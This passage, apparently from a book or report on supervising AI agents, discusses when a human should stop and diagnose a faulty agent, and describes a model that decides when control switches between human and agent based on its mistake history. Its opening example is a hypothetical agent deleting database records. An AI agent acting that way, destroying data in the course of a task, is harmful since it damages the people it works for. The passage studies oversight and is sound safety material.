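A supervisor should normally start diagnosing the problem once the agent is in a safe state, and finish before the agent regains the access involved. If an agent is deleting 5% of a database's original records every minute, a supervisor who spends four minutes working out why before stopping it will lose another 20% of them.

A second person can start looking for the cause immediately, as half of one reactor crew did in the 1994 simulator study. This works well if the search doesn't delay the first response. When no safe state exists, as with the agent directing ambulances, someone has to do some diagnosis while a backup system or another person keeps the service running.

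The supervisor doesn't always need a complete diagnosis before letting other work continue. If the log shows that only the customer table is affected, the agent might safely go on drafting emails for review. But restoring its write access without knowing the cause could restart the damage.

### A model of when to take control and give it back

An agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another, because it can build on its earlier error. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* uses this idea to work out when a human should take over and when the agent should work alone again. The model has five main variables:

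- the quality of the project;
- whether a human is directing the work or the agent is working alone;
- the rate at which the agent makes new mistakes;
- how much effort the human puts into checking;
- how urgently control should switch between them.

With one type of mistake, the rate used in the simulations has the form

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+(1-e)\sum_{t_k<t}A\,\bigl(1+\rho(t-t_k)\bigr)^{-\beta}.$$

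Here $\mu$ is the ordinary rate of mistakes, $t_k$ is the time of an earlier mistake and $e$ is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Each mistake raises the rate by $A$ at first, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the effect fades. If $\mu$ is 0.1 mistakes an hour and $A$ is 0.4, one mistake raises the rate to 0.5 without checking, or to 0.3 with checking at half effort. With $\rho=1$ and $\beta=2$, the rate without checking falls to 0.2 after an hour.

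The model weighs the project's value against the costs of running it, checking, switching and unpredictable results. A program learns a policy from simulated projects, using the history of mistakes, rather than applying a single threshold for takeover. In an example run, takeover became more urgent after the agent made mistakes. When a human was in charge and no new mistakes appeared, checking decreased and the case for returning control to the agent grew stronger. A recent cluster of mistakes can justify further checking even after the project's quality has recovered.

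The learned policy scored better than leaving either the agent or the human in charge throughout. The share of time it put the human in charge depended heavily on the assumptions. For projects that started under the agent's control, that share was 0.9% when past mistakes had half their standard effect on future ones, 46.4% at the standard effect and 73.6% at one and a half times that effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its standard level to 25% above cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

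Some evidence supports the basic idea. In records from two sets of agent runs, forecasting models that included earlier mistakes predicted later ones better than similar models without that history. But this doesn't show that human checking would have prevented the later mistakes. The researchers tested the switching policy only in simulations that assumed checking works.

The model also can't guarantee an immediate switch, so a critical failure needs an immediate override outside it. The model only sets the rate $\nu$ at which control switches, and the chance that control changes within time $h$ is $1-e^{-\nu h}$. At six switches an hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and the chance of a switch within five minutes is only 39%.

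The model's most doubtful assumptions are that the human, though costly, is reliable, and that the supervisor sees each mistake promptly and knows its type. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects. If a company fed the model every alarm from a trigger that is right 1% of the time, nearly all the mistakes recorded in its history would be false alarms, and humans would keep taking over healthy projects. The company could confirm each alarm before counting it, but a real problem might spread during the check.
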